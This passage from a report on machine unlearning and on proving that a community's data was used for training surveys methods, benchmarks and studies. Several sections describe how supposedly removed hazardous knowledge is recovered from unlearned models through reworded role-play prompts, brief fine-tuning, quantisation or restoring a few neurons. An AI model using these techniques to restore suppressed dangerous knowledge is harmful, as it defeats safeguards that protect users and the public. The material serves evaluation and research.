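Here R is a sample of text to retain, h(x) is the chosen layer's output for text x, h_0(x) is the original model's output at that layer, c sets the size of the random target, and α sets the weight of the retain term. For text like the forget set, the layer then outputs something close to noise, which later layers can make little use of. The layer's output stays nearly the same for other text.

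Researchers developed representation misdirection to keep hazardous knowledge out of models' answers. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression rather than removal, because the information may still be in the weights. In Rezaei and colleagues' test with the invented authors, it hid more facts than NPO or the forget vector and did less damage to the model's answers about the other authors. But its answers came closest to the reference model's on only 8% of the questions, because the model often refused to answer. Rezaei and colleagues note that a refusal may reveal that the text was in the forget set.

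Like a filter, representation misdirection could suit the 300 ceremonial phrases but would not end the use of the nation's ordinary sentences.

### Removal with a mathematical guarantee

Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a proof that the result meets the (ε, δ) conditions. It works best for simple models such as logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Their training error is convex, meaning it forms a bowl with a single lowest point, where training always ends. Removing a record moves that point slightly. A developer can estimate the move from the bowl's slope and curvature and calculate how far off the estimate could be. Random noise, which many of these methods add during the original training, hides an error of that size.

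A large language model does not meet these assumptions. Its training error has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. Without the withdrawn texts, training might have ended at a different low point, so the curvature around the present weights is little help in estimating how far away the reference model is. The calculation would also be enormous, because a full table of curvature for 32 billion weights would have about 10^21 entries.

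Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe attempts to extend certified removal to neural networks. Several don't require the error to be convex but still assume that it is smooth, meaning that its slope changes only gradually as the weights change. A more recent method needs neither assumption. It limits the size of each update, adds noise to the weights and fine-tunes the model on retained data. The noise can noticeably harm performance as the number of weights grows, and the developer must tune the settings for each model and dataset.

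Large requests weaken the guarantee further. In differential privacy, a limit of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. Even with a very strict limit of 0.001 per sentence, the limit for 20,000 sentences would be 20. Probabilities could then differ by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee would have no practical value. As with SISA and replay, a guarantee that works for one person's record may be of little use when a whole people withdraws its data.

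Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues instead propose protecting the data before training. The developer trains a model on an anonymised version of the data, then fine-tunes it on the originals. When someone withdraws, the developer fine-tunes the first model again on the remaining originals, so the withdrawn data can influence the result only through its anonymised version. They tested this on four datasets of tables and images, and argue that anonymisation satisfies the legal right to erasure. It would not satisfy a people that wants to end the use of its language data, because the model would still be trained on the anonymised version.

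### Why the order of training matters

Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO are local methods, meaning they adjust the weights using only calculations on the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves a limit on such methods for linear models like the two-weight example, but with more weights than the data can determine. In the theorem, one model trains on dataset A and then B, while another trains on B and then A. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set.

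The two orders leave the models with slightly different weights, and gradient ascent magnifies the difference. In the two-weight example, if two models' predictions for text A differ by 0.01, they differ by 0.58 after ten reversed steps. The theorem shows that, after enough steps t, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new data is at least

C(1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and the step size. A quantity of this form grows exponentially. Sooner or later the models are so far apart that at most one of them can be close to any given reference model.

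Using a separate reference model for each order of training would not make the method work over many steps, because the distance between two fixed reference models does not grow. The case for separate reference models is stronger over a few steps.

The experiments on language models largely avoid this problem. They used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights and trained each on four datasets: instruction following, facts about invented authors, maths and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and they came first, second, third or last while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. Without the refusals, the training sequence is the same in all four cases, so all four models have the same reference. The models still diverged from one another within a few steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO.

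In nearly every combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the forget set came last in training. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when they came first and by 2.9 when they came last. The order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answers, and gradient ascent then targeted one of them. Only the targeted wording became less likely under four of the six training orders, but both did under the other two. If the same happened with the nation's dictionary, a method could remove a sentence and its paraphrase from one model but leave the paraphrase in another.

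A provider might still find settings that work for its own model, but success on one model is weak evidence about other models. The theorem covers only gradient ascent on linear models, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

The paper's theorem also does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for removal during training, or certified removal. A method with a retain term therefore falls outside the theorem, but a small sample of general text may not be enough retained data. Complicated removals may need an amount that grows with the whole dataset, in which case the method loses much of its computational advantage over retraining.

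The data a model was trained on last is therefore the hardest to remove with local methods, but removing it by replay takes the least compute. A provider that used a dictionary only in its final fine-tuning phase, and kept the checkpoint from before that phase, has little reason to use gradient ascent. It can go back to the checkpoint and repeat the phase without the dictionary.

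## Tests of forgetting and what they miss

A provider that adjusts a finished model instead of retraining it has to check whether the adjustment worked. Most researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of data and questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Some methods now score almost perfectly on one well-known benchmark, but researchers have recovered much of the supposedly forgotten content from models with such scores.

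### How a test is built

A test of unlearning needs a forget set, a retain set, a reference model and a score. For the nation's dictionary, the forget set would be the 20,000 sentences, including the copies on other sites. Testers would draw the retain set from material where damage is most likely, such as the bilingual newspaper and the neighbouring people's stories. The score might be the share of sentences the model can complete.

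The target for an unlearned model is the reference model's score. Suppose the original model completes 40% of the dictionary's sentences, and the reference model, retrained without them, completes 6% because some are predictable phrases. An unlearned model that completes 25% has kept too much. One that completes none has also missed the target, although its score would look perfect without the reference model for comparison.

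### TOFU and its 200 invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each one, including their birthplace, parents' jobs, books and awards, and 20 questions and answers about them. A model can learn about these authors only from the benchmark, so the testers know exactly where its information came from. They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model is the same starting model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

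For each question about a removed author, the software calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

One test of forgetting divides the average probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer, adjusting each probability for the answer's length. The right answer is reworded because a model may give a higher probability to the exact sentence it was trained on. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.10 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model not trained on any text about her might give 0.20 and 0.18, a ratio of 0.90.

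The testers then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the list of ratios from the unlearned model with the list from the reference model. For every possible value of the ratio, the test compares the share of each list that falls below that value, and it takes the largest difference. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a score below 0.05 conventionally means the models differ.

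Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent, on two models. No method reached 0.05 when there were two authors to remove. Some scores rose when there were more, but the models with high scores were unusable. When one method removed ten authors from Llama 2 7B, performance fell sharply on the authors meant to stay, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. If the same happened with the dictionary, the neighbouring people's stories would be at more risk than the model's knowledge of geography.

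A high forget quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test can miss a difference that exists. A test on two authors has only 40 questions. If the largest gap between the two lists is 10 percentage points, the p-value is about 0.99 with 40 questions and about 0.04 with 400. A provider could therefore improve its score by testing on fewer questions.

The benchmark is also easier than a real withdrawal. Each invented author appears in one place, and the model learns about all of them in a short final phase of training. Maini and colleagues point out that real requests begin with finding the data to forget, which the benchmark supplies.

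### The six criteria of MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting in models with 7 billion weights, using real texts (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels). Three of its criteria reflect what the data's owner would want: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three matter to the provider: the model should stay useful, and it should cope with large removals and with successive ones.

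The first two criteria and the test of usefulness use ROUGE, which measures how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct text. These are some of the results for the news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recites removed articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
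| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

Used alone, gradient ascent and NPO score zero in the first two columns because they wreck the model. The retrained model scores well above zero in both, since some overlap comes from ordinary phrasing and guesswork. When combined with training on retained text, NPO stops the model from reciting the articles but leaves most of its ability to answer questions about them. Task vectors, which subtract the effect of extra training on the forget set from the finished model, preserve performance on the retained articles but remove almost nothing.

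For the third criterion, Lee and colleagues used membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. Some methods went too far, such as NPO with training on retained text, which made the removed articles look less like training data than news the model had never been trained on. That difference could itself reveal that somebody had asked for their removal.

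Lee and colleagues increased the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and found that the models became less useful as it grew. They also removed four sets of 0.8 million tokens one after another, and performance tended to fall with each removal. This matters for collective withdrawal, because a provider that handled requests from several peoples one at a time might damage its model a little more with each. It could wait and process the requests together, but the forget set would then be larger, which also made the models less useful in these tests.

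A method that matched the retrained model on all the criteria would have passed a demanding test, but the result would hold only for the questions the testers asked, in the form they used.

### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft changed the form of the questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on all the TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods work only through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The forget quality of these two methods was already modest with two authors to remove, and fell below 0.01 with twenty.

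The team tested the other four methods further with the 40 questions about two removed authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. This produced 1,280 scored answers, 320 for each method.

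| Method | Forget quality | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible substitute answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| Representation misdirection | 0.765 | 84.3% |

In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, posted on Microsoft Research's blog in November 2026, researchers reported that SimNPO had an almost perfect forget quality but a leak rate only 12.8 points below that of a model with no unlearning. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all stayed above 0.94 when they removed twenty authors and used 400 questions, so the small number of questions does not explain the high scores.

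The exact leak rates are somewhat uncertain. Gupta and colleagues don't report a leak rate for a model never trained on the two authors, though such a model would guess some answers correctly. In the paper's main example, the recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. The automatic scoring also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the software on seven. In two of the other three, the model had invented a plausible falsehood, which the software counted as a leak.

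Other answers are harder to explain away. The model treated with NPO reproduced word for word a long made-up sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his style. The study is therefore good evidence that much of the content remained in the models, but it does not establish how much.

Indirect questions can also get around unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared questions about a single removed fact with questions that require the model to combine several facts. For five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, the multi-fact questions recovered more of the removed information on most of the models tested. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts left in a model can make it possible to infer a removed one, even when the model's confidence in them is low. If a provider removed a ceremony's name but left its season, its location and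 the family that leads it, a user might still get the name by asking about those details.

### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic published a study in November 2026 that looked for removed knowledge inside models. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese AI news outlet's account of the study, describes tests with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on 23 models that various methods had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the same as blind guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answers themselves. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

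They also found that gradient ascent, NPO and two related methods appeared to let the model work out the answer about halfway through its layers, then suppress it near the end. The methods that did well on the ordinary test instead made text about hacking disrupt the model's internal calculations. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, the small units inside its layers. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

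The study concludes that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it. Developers designed the methods to keep dangerous answers from users, not to honour withdrawn consent, but providers would use several of them, including NPO, to remove a community's data.

### Knowledge that returns after further training

A little further training can undo unlearning, even when the training text is not in the forget set. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. After unlearning by representation misdirection, it answered 29.9% correctly, not far above chance. Training on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%.

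Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran a stricter version in 2024. They split the removed facts into two groups, chosen so that nobody could work out one group from the other, and trained the model again on the first group only. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元. The further training had not supplied those facts, so the model must have kept them in some form.

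Further training may restore text that a model seemed to have forgotten, which is a serious problem for open weights. Somebody with a few pages of the nation's dictionary could train a downloaded model on them and might recover sentences from other pages. A provider that keeps its weights private can prevent outsiders from doing this, but its own later fine-tuning could accidentally have the same effect, so it should repeat its tests after every update.

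Some models recover much more than others. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave unlearned versions of four models the same amount of further training, and sixteen versions recovered more than five percentage points of accuracy on the forget set. Unlearning had noticeably changed fourteen of these without wrecking them. Versions that it had barely changed had almost no lost accuracy to recover. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three versions that unlearning had wrecked also barely recovered. A provider that reports low recovery should therefore also report how much the model had forgotten and whether it still works.

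Testers may not need to train a model further to predict whether removed knowledge will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audited 398 unlearned models by measuring how accessible the removed knowledge still was in each. In one version of the analysis, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with later recovery. That is strong enough to pick out suspicious models, but it would not show that any particular model has lost the knowledge.

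### Knowledge that returns after compression

Developers often compress a model before offering it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The most common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that reducing the weights to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, brought back a substantial part of what models had supposedly forgotten. The LessWrong post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reproduces this finding on the TOFU benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B. It also tests pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero.

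Rounding is a plausible explanation. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.534 to 0.513, and compression then rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods are particularly vulnerable to this because they tend to make small changes, since large ones damage the rest of the model.

The recovery can be accidental. A provider might test the full model, find that the dictionary's sentences are gone, and then offer its customers a compressed version in which some of them have returned. It can guard against this by testing every version it releases. But if the weights are open, other people can make compressed versions without the provider knowing.

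### Similar records

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested what happens when the training data contains records similar to a removed one. They built three image datasets, in which each target had slightly altered copies, and one question-and-answer dataset, in which each target had paraphrases. They then removed only the targets. Most methods left the influence of the similar records in place. Those records could keep the target's content in the model, so that it still gave something like the removed answer. This happened even when the team retrained image models from scratch.

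They regard this as a failure of unlearning, because they think unlearning should remove all of a record's influence, including what it shares with similar records. Under retraining equivalence, this result is expected when the copies are left out of the forget set. If the provider removes one spelling of a sentence but leaves a language course's modernised spelling in the data, a test on either version may show that the model still largely retains the sentence.

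If a neighbouring people has agreed to share a similar story, the test should not count what the model learned from that story as a leak.

### Tests that disturb what they measure

The evidence that knowledge returns also has a weakness, because a test can teach a model what it is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy improved on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. Since the authors are unrelated, the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. In an unlearned model, the same improvement would have looked like returning knowledge.

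Prompts can carry information too. In one type of test, software searches for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right choice for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. They also found that a string developed on another model raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% in an ordinary model that had never undergone unlearning.

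Results also depend on the answer format. With one of these strings, an unlearned model chose the correct letter 53.9% of the time but wrote the correct answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time. Anthropic's study, by contrast, found models that failed to choose the right letter but still favoured the right text. Neither format is reliable by itself, and Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and stating how much information a test puts into the model.

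These objections do not apply equally to all the evidence. Deeb and Roger chose facts that the extra training could not supply, although training on a familiar question format might still have helped a little. Compression adds no text. A good general safeguard is to run the same test on the reference model. Suppose five training examples raise the unlearned model's score by 30 points. If they raise the reference model's score by 28, most of that gain probably came from the examples. If they raise it by only 2, the unlearned model had probably kept the knowledge.

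### Removal in one language, questions in another

The dictionary pairs each sentence with an English translation, so a provider would need to test both languages. After the provider removes the English side, the model might no longer answer in English but still give the sentence to a speaker who asks in the nation's language. The content could also survive in English if the provider worked mainly on the original sentences.

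Gupta and colleagues gathered some evidence on the first possibility by removing the two TOFU authors in English, then translating the 40 questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

The scoring may partly explain this reassuring result. The team counted an answer as a leak if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, but did not check this threshold against human judgement. If the reference answer was in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would have scored zero. The model may also never have been able to answer these questions well in Hindi or Japanese, and there is no leak rate from before unlearning to rule this out. The questions were plain translations, without the rewriting that raised the leak rates in English.

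All seven are major languages with a great deal of text online. TOFU and MUSE are in English, so neither benchmark nor the multilingual test covers an Indigenous language. The result is unlikely to carry over directly to one, because a model's knowledge of a small language may depend heavily on the dictionary itself. The community would also have to take part in the testing, since only speakers of the language can write the questions and judge the answers.

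### The missing reference model

TOFU and MUSE compare an unlearned model with a reference model fine-tuned without the forget set. The reference model costs very little to make because the testers add the data in a short fine-tuning phase, which they can repeat without the forget set. For text scattered through a web crawl, they would have to repeat the pretraining, at an estimated $140 million for a frontier model. A provider that had paid for that could release the reference model instead of the unlearned one.

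One reference model may not be enough, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of a model to measure this variation. They consider that many copies unaffordable for large language models.

The stand-ins that Yoon and colleagues suggest have limits. An old checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned afterwards, and a small model retrained without the dictionary may learn less from the remaining texts than a large one would. The nation could supply similar sentences that it has never published, and the provider could check whether the model now predicts the removed sentences only as well as the unpublished ones. But this check would require the nation to give the provider more of its language.

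*How to Sketch a Learning Algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes predicting how a model would behave if it were retrained without some of its data, instead of retraining it. Any such prediction depends on assumptions about how removing data affects training. A provider could test those assumptions on models small enough to retrain, but would have to argue that they also hold for the large one.

Without a reference model, a tester can show that unlearning failed but cannot easily show that it succeeded. If a model recites a long sentence that exists only in the dictionary, the model still retains it. If the model doesn't recite it, the tester may have asked in the wrong way, or the unlearning method may be suppressing the sentence without removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from genuine forgetting.

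### When suppression may be enough

A provider could reply that these tests set the wrong standard, because few customers rewrite a question eight ways or retrain a model to recover one fact, and a model that doesn't reveal the content in ordinary use prevents most of the harm. Feng and colleagues also found that tests can exaggerate how much a model retains. The provider's argument is reasonable for many requests. A person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating her old address mainly needs it to leave the address out when people ask about her, and a method that achieves this today may help her more than retraining next year.

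The argument is strongest when the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can repair the model and watch for attempts to recover the forgotten data. It is much weaker for open weights, because users can retrain and compress them without the provider knowing.

Suppression also works less well for the nation than for the person with the old address. A determined collector might spend days trying to recover the 300 ceremonial phrases, and one success is enough to put them back on the web. Suppression does not address the nation's objection to the use of its ordinary sentences.

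## Showing that a community's data was used

Tests of forgetting begin with data that the testers know was used in training. A community that withdraws consent often has to show first that its data was used, because otherwise the provider can reply that it has nothing to remove. The Algonquian editors knew because the students had written to them. A community without such evidence can test how the model behaves, look for marks that it had planted in its texts, or rely on what the provider discloses.

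### Testing a single text

Membership inference can test whether a provider trained a model on a particular text. The MUSE benchmark uses the same method to check whether removed texts still look like training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, so showing that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient. Researchers call these tests attacks for this reason, although a community would use one as evidence that its data was used.

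The simplest test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/n) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n)

where p_1 is the probability the model gives to the first token, p_2 the probability it gives to the second token after the first, and so on. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them.

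Suppose a model was not trained on a three-token sentence and gives its tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, for a loss of 1.54. Training on the sentence might change the probabilities to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125, lowering the loss to 1.39. A tester who counts every text with a loss below 1.45 as used would be right in both cases. But the model might have a loss of 0.80 on a common greeting that was never in its training data, because the greeting is predictable. The tester would wrongly count the greeting as used, and a community relying on this false positive would accuse the provider of something it did not do.

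The change in this example is also exaggerated. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, training once on a document made its tokens only about 2% more probable on average.

Stronger tests account for how predictable a text is by comparing the suspect model with reference models. In the best-known version, LiRA, the tester trains many models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles more. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), this usually requires dozens of models, which makes it prohibitively expensive for large ones.

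### Results on large language models

Researchers usually report an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text that was not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Some promising early results may reflect the age of the text rather than its use in training. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reported an AUC of 0.86 for books, but the books it treated as unused in training had become available only after the model's release, so a test could score well just by separating older books from newer ones. Maini, Jia and colleagues demonstrated this problem with Wikipedia articles in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They replaced the used articles in a popular benchmark with others from the same period that the model had never been trained on. A leading test still distinguished these from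 newer articles, with an AUC of 0.7.

The scores fell almost to chance in a fairer comparison, which took used and unused texts from the same collections. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests this way on models with up to 12 billion weights. Nearly all the AUCs were below 0.6, except on computer code. The models had trained on most texts only about once, among a vast number of others. The used and unused texts also overlapped. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unused Wikipedia passage appeared somewhere in the training data.

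Tests that use more compute have since done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models and ran LiRA with 128 reference models at a time. The AUC reached 0.699 under typical training conditions and 0.797 for a model that had gone through its data ten times. In one experiment, where half the texts in the pool were unused, the test was wrong about 287 of the 1,000 texts it most confidently identified as used.

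*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar limits for 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models. The best test had an average AUC of 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the used and unused texts, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* provides the cleanest measurement. It matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the last part of a model's pretraining. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, but without the inserted documents. With this almost ideal reference model, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the basic test caught 3.8% of the used ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of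 text caught 31.4%.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. Suppose a community tests 1,000 documents, and a provider trained on 100 of them. The basic test would correctly flag about 4 of those 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about 70% of the accusations would be false. If the provider had used half the documents, about 21% would be false. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's flags also became much less reliable when only a minority of the records had been used, as is realistic.

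Repetition makes detection easier. When the researchers inserted academic papers repeatedly, the test began to detect most of them somewhere between four and eight insertions. A proverb that many sites quote may therefore be detectable even though an ordinary dictionary sentence is not.

### The case against membership inference as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. To prove that a provider used a text, an accuser has to show that the test result would be very unlikely if the provider had left the text out. This requires knowing how often the test would flag models trained in the same way without the text. An outsider cannot measure this false-positive rate because they do not know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to train such models.

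Accusers usually substitute other texts for the missing models, and Zhang and colleagues reject each kind of substitute:

- Texts published after the model's training data ends differ in topic and style.
- Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but they can only support claims about recent material, which the provider may not have collected.
- An author's unpublished drafts have never been online, but the published version may have influenced other pages that the provider did use.

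They illustrate the problem with drafts by imagining that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to a passage about Harry Potter than to the same passage about Leo Osborne, because so many other people have written about Harry Potter.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that weren't used in training but resemble ones that were. They describe how an accused company could discredit an auditor by showing the judge these errors.

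The argument is convincing where the training data is secret, but weaker for models with published data and training code, because somebody could train a model without the text, at least if the model is small. A community may also not need proof, since even a test with an uncertain error rate could give a regulator good reason to ask the provider to search its files.

### Pooling evidence from a whole collection

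A community usually wants to know whether a model was trained on its collection, which is easier to test than whether it was trained on a single record. Dataset inference tests for this by pooling weak signals from many records. Maini and colleagues have proposed one version.

1. The author supplies published texts that the provider may have used, and unpublished texts of the same kind.
2. An arbiter with access to the model's loss runs 52 membership tests on part of each set.
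3. A simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each test for this kind of text.
4. The arbiter applies the weighted score to the remaining texts and checks whether the published ones look more familiar to the model than chance would explain.

In tests on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with 20 parts, the method detected the use of all 20 parts when given 1,000 texts from each. It gave no false positives when neither set of texts had been used for training.

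Pooling records helps because each one can give only weak evidence that it was used. Suppose training on a record shifts its score by 0.18 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores between records). Testing a single record would then be almost useless, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold with 1% false positives would catch 1.6% of used records.

The average score of 400 independent records varies much less than a single score. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is 1/√400, or 0.05 standard deviations. A shift of 0.18 standard deviations therefore puts the average 3.6 standard errors from the baseline, which is the average score the records would have had if the model had not been trained on them. This assumes the tester knows the baseline exactly. The evidence is weaker if the tester has to estimate it from unused records.

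| Baseline | Distance in standard errors | Chance of a result this large without training |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 3.6 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Estimated from 400 unused records | 2.5 | 1 in 180 |
| Estimated from 50 unused records | 1.2 | 1 in 9 |

Sentences from one dictionary are not fully independent either, because they share words and speakers. If 400 of them contain as much information as 100 independent records, the distance in the first row falls to 1.8.

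In practice, the shift can be larger. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 13 matched pairs of documents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting use at the 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a public checkpoint from before that stage of training. About 89% of the average effect remained after the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. But the researchers had a matching unused document for every pair, and a community may not be able to find such documents.

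### A small language with nothing left to compare

If nearly every text in the nation's language is already online, a provider could have used all of those texts. Texts that remain offline, such as sentences the dictionary's editors rejected, private letters or a linguist's field notes, may differ from the dictionary. Speakers could write new sentences, but these might contain newer words or reflect a younger generation's style. Any of these texts might be harder for the model to predict for reasons other than their absence from the training data.

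Adding more records does not correct such a mismatch, and it can make a false accusation look stronger. If the comparison sentences were harder by 0.10 standard deviations and the provider had used neither set, 400 dictionary sentences would appear 2 standard errors more familiar than they should, and 1,600 would appear 4 standard errors more familiar.

Dataset inference can fail even on one person's writing. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and trained a model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts they had not used for training. In all five versions of the experiment, the method wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on those posts, because the blogger's posts varied in subject.

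Recordings can mislead a test in the same way. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 on a widely used speech dataset. But a classifier using only the sound of the recordings, without access to the model, scored 0.998. An archive's old tapes would probably differ at least as much from recordings a community makes today.

Comparing a new model with an older one does not avoid the problem, because training on related texts also makes a text more probable. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, academic papers that were never inserted still became about 4% more probable per token because the model had trained on other papers that were. A paper's own inclusion added only about 2%. A newspaper archive in the nation's language could make every sentence in the dictionary more probable, even if the provider had excluded the dictionary.

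Zhao and colleagues solve this by generating the comparison set. They train a language model on some of the author's texts and use it to write new endings for others. They then train one classifier to distinguish real endings from generated ones by their text alone, and another that also receives the suspect model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the author's texts were probably used. The method was correct for the blogger, and for both used and unused texts from 16 collections.

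This method may not work as well for a small language, because the generator has to write convincing sentences and 20,000 examples may not be enough to train it to do that. The nation would also have to let somebody train another language model on its sentences.

### Marks planted in advance

A community can create a valid baseline by planting marks in its texts before publishing them. Zhang and colleagues describe a test based on random strings, which researchers call canaries. An editor generates 10,000 random strings, chooses one by lot and puts it on a dictionary page. Later, a tester ranks all 10,000 by the model's loss. If the provider did not train on the published string, it has no reason to rank higher than the others. The probability that it lands among the k lowest losses out of N strings is then at most

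k/N

With 10,000 strings, treating a rank among the lowest 100 as evidence that the data was used gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The test needs no reference model because the editor knows how the string was chosen. The guarantee holds only if the choice was random and did not influence anything else in the training data.

A string that appears only once may leave too weak a trace to detect, so an editor could put a different string on each of 100 pages. If the model wasn't trained on those pages, the strings' ranks would average 50% of the way down the list, with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. An average of 40% would be about 3.5 standard errors below that, which is strong evidence that the pages were used.

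Marks can also show which copy a provider used. If the digitised thesis quotes a sentence without its page's string, a model trained only on the thesis should show no sign of the mark. An archive could give each research partner a version with different strings and find out whose copy reached a provider. But a mark is evidence only for the page or version that carried it. It does not show that the provider used every sentence in that text or what the model learned from it.

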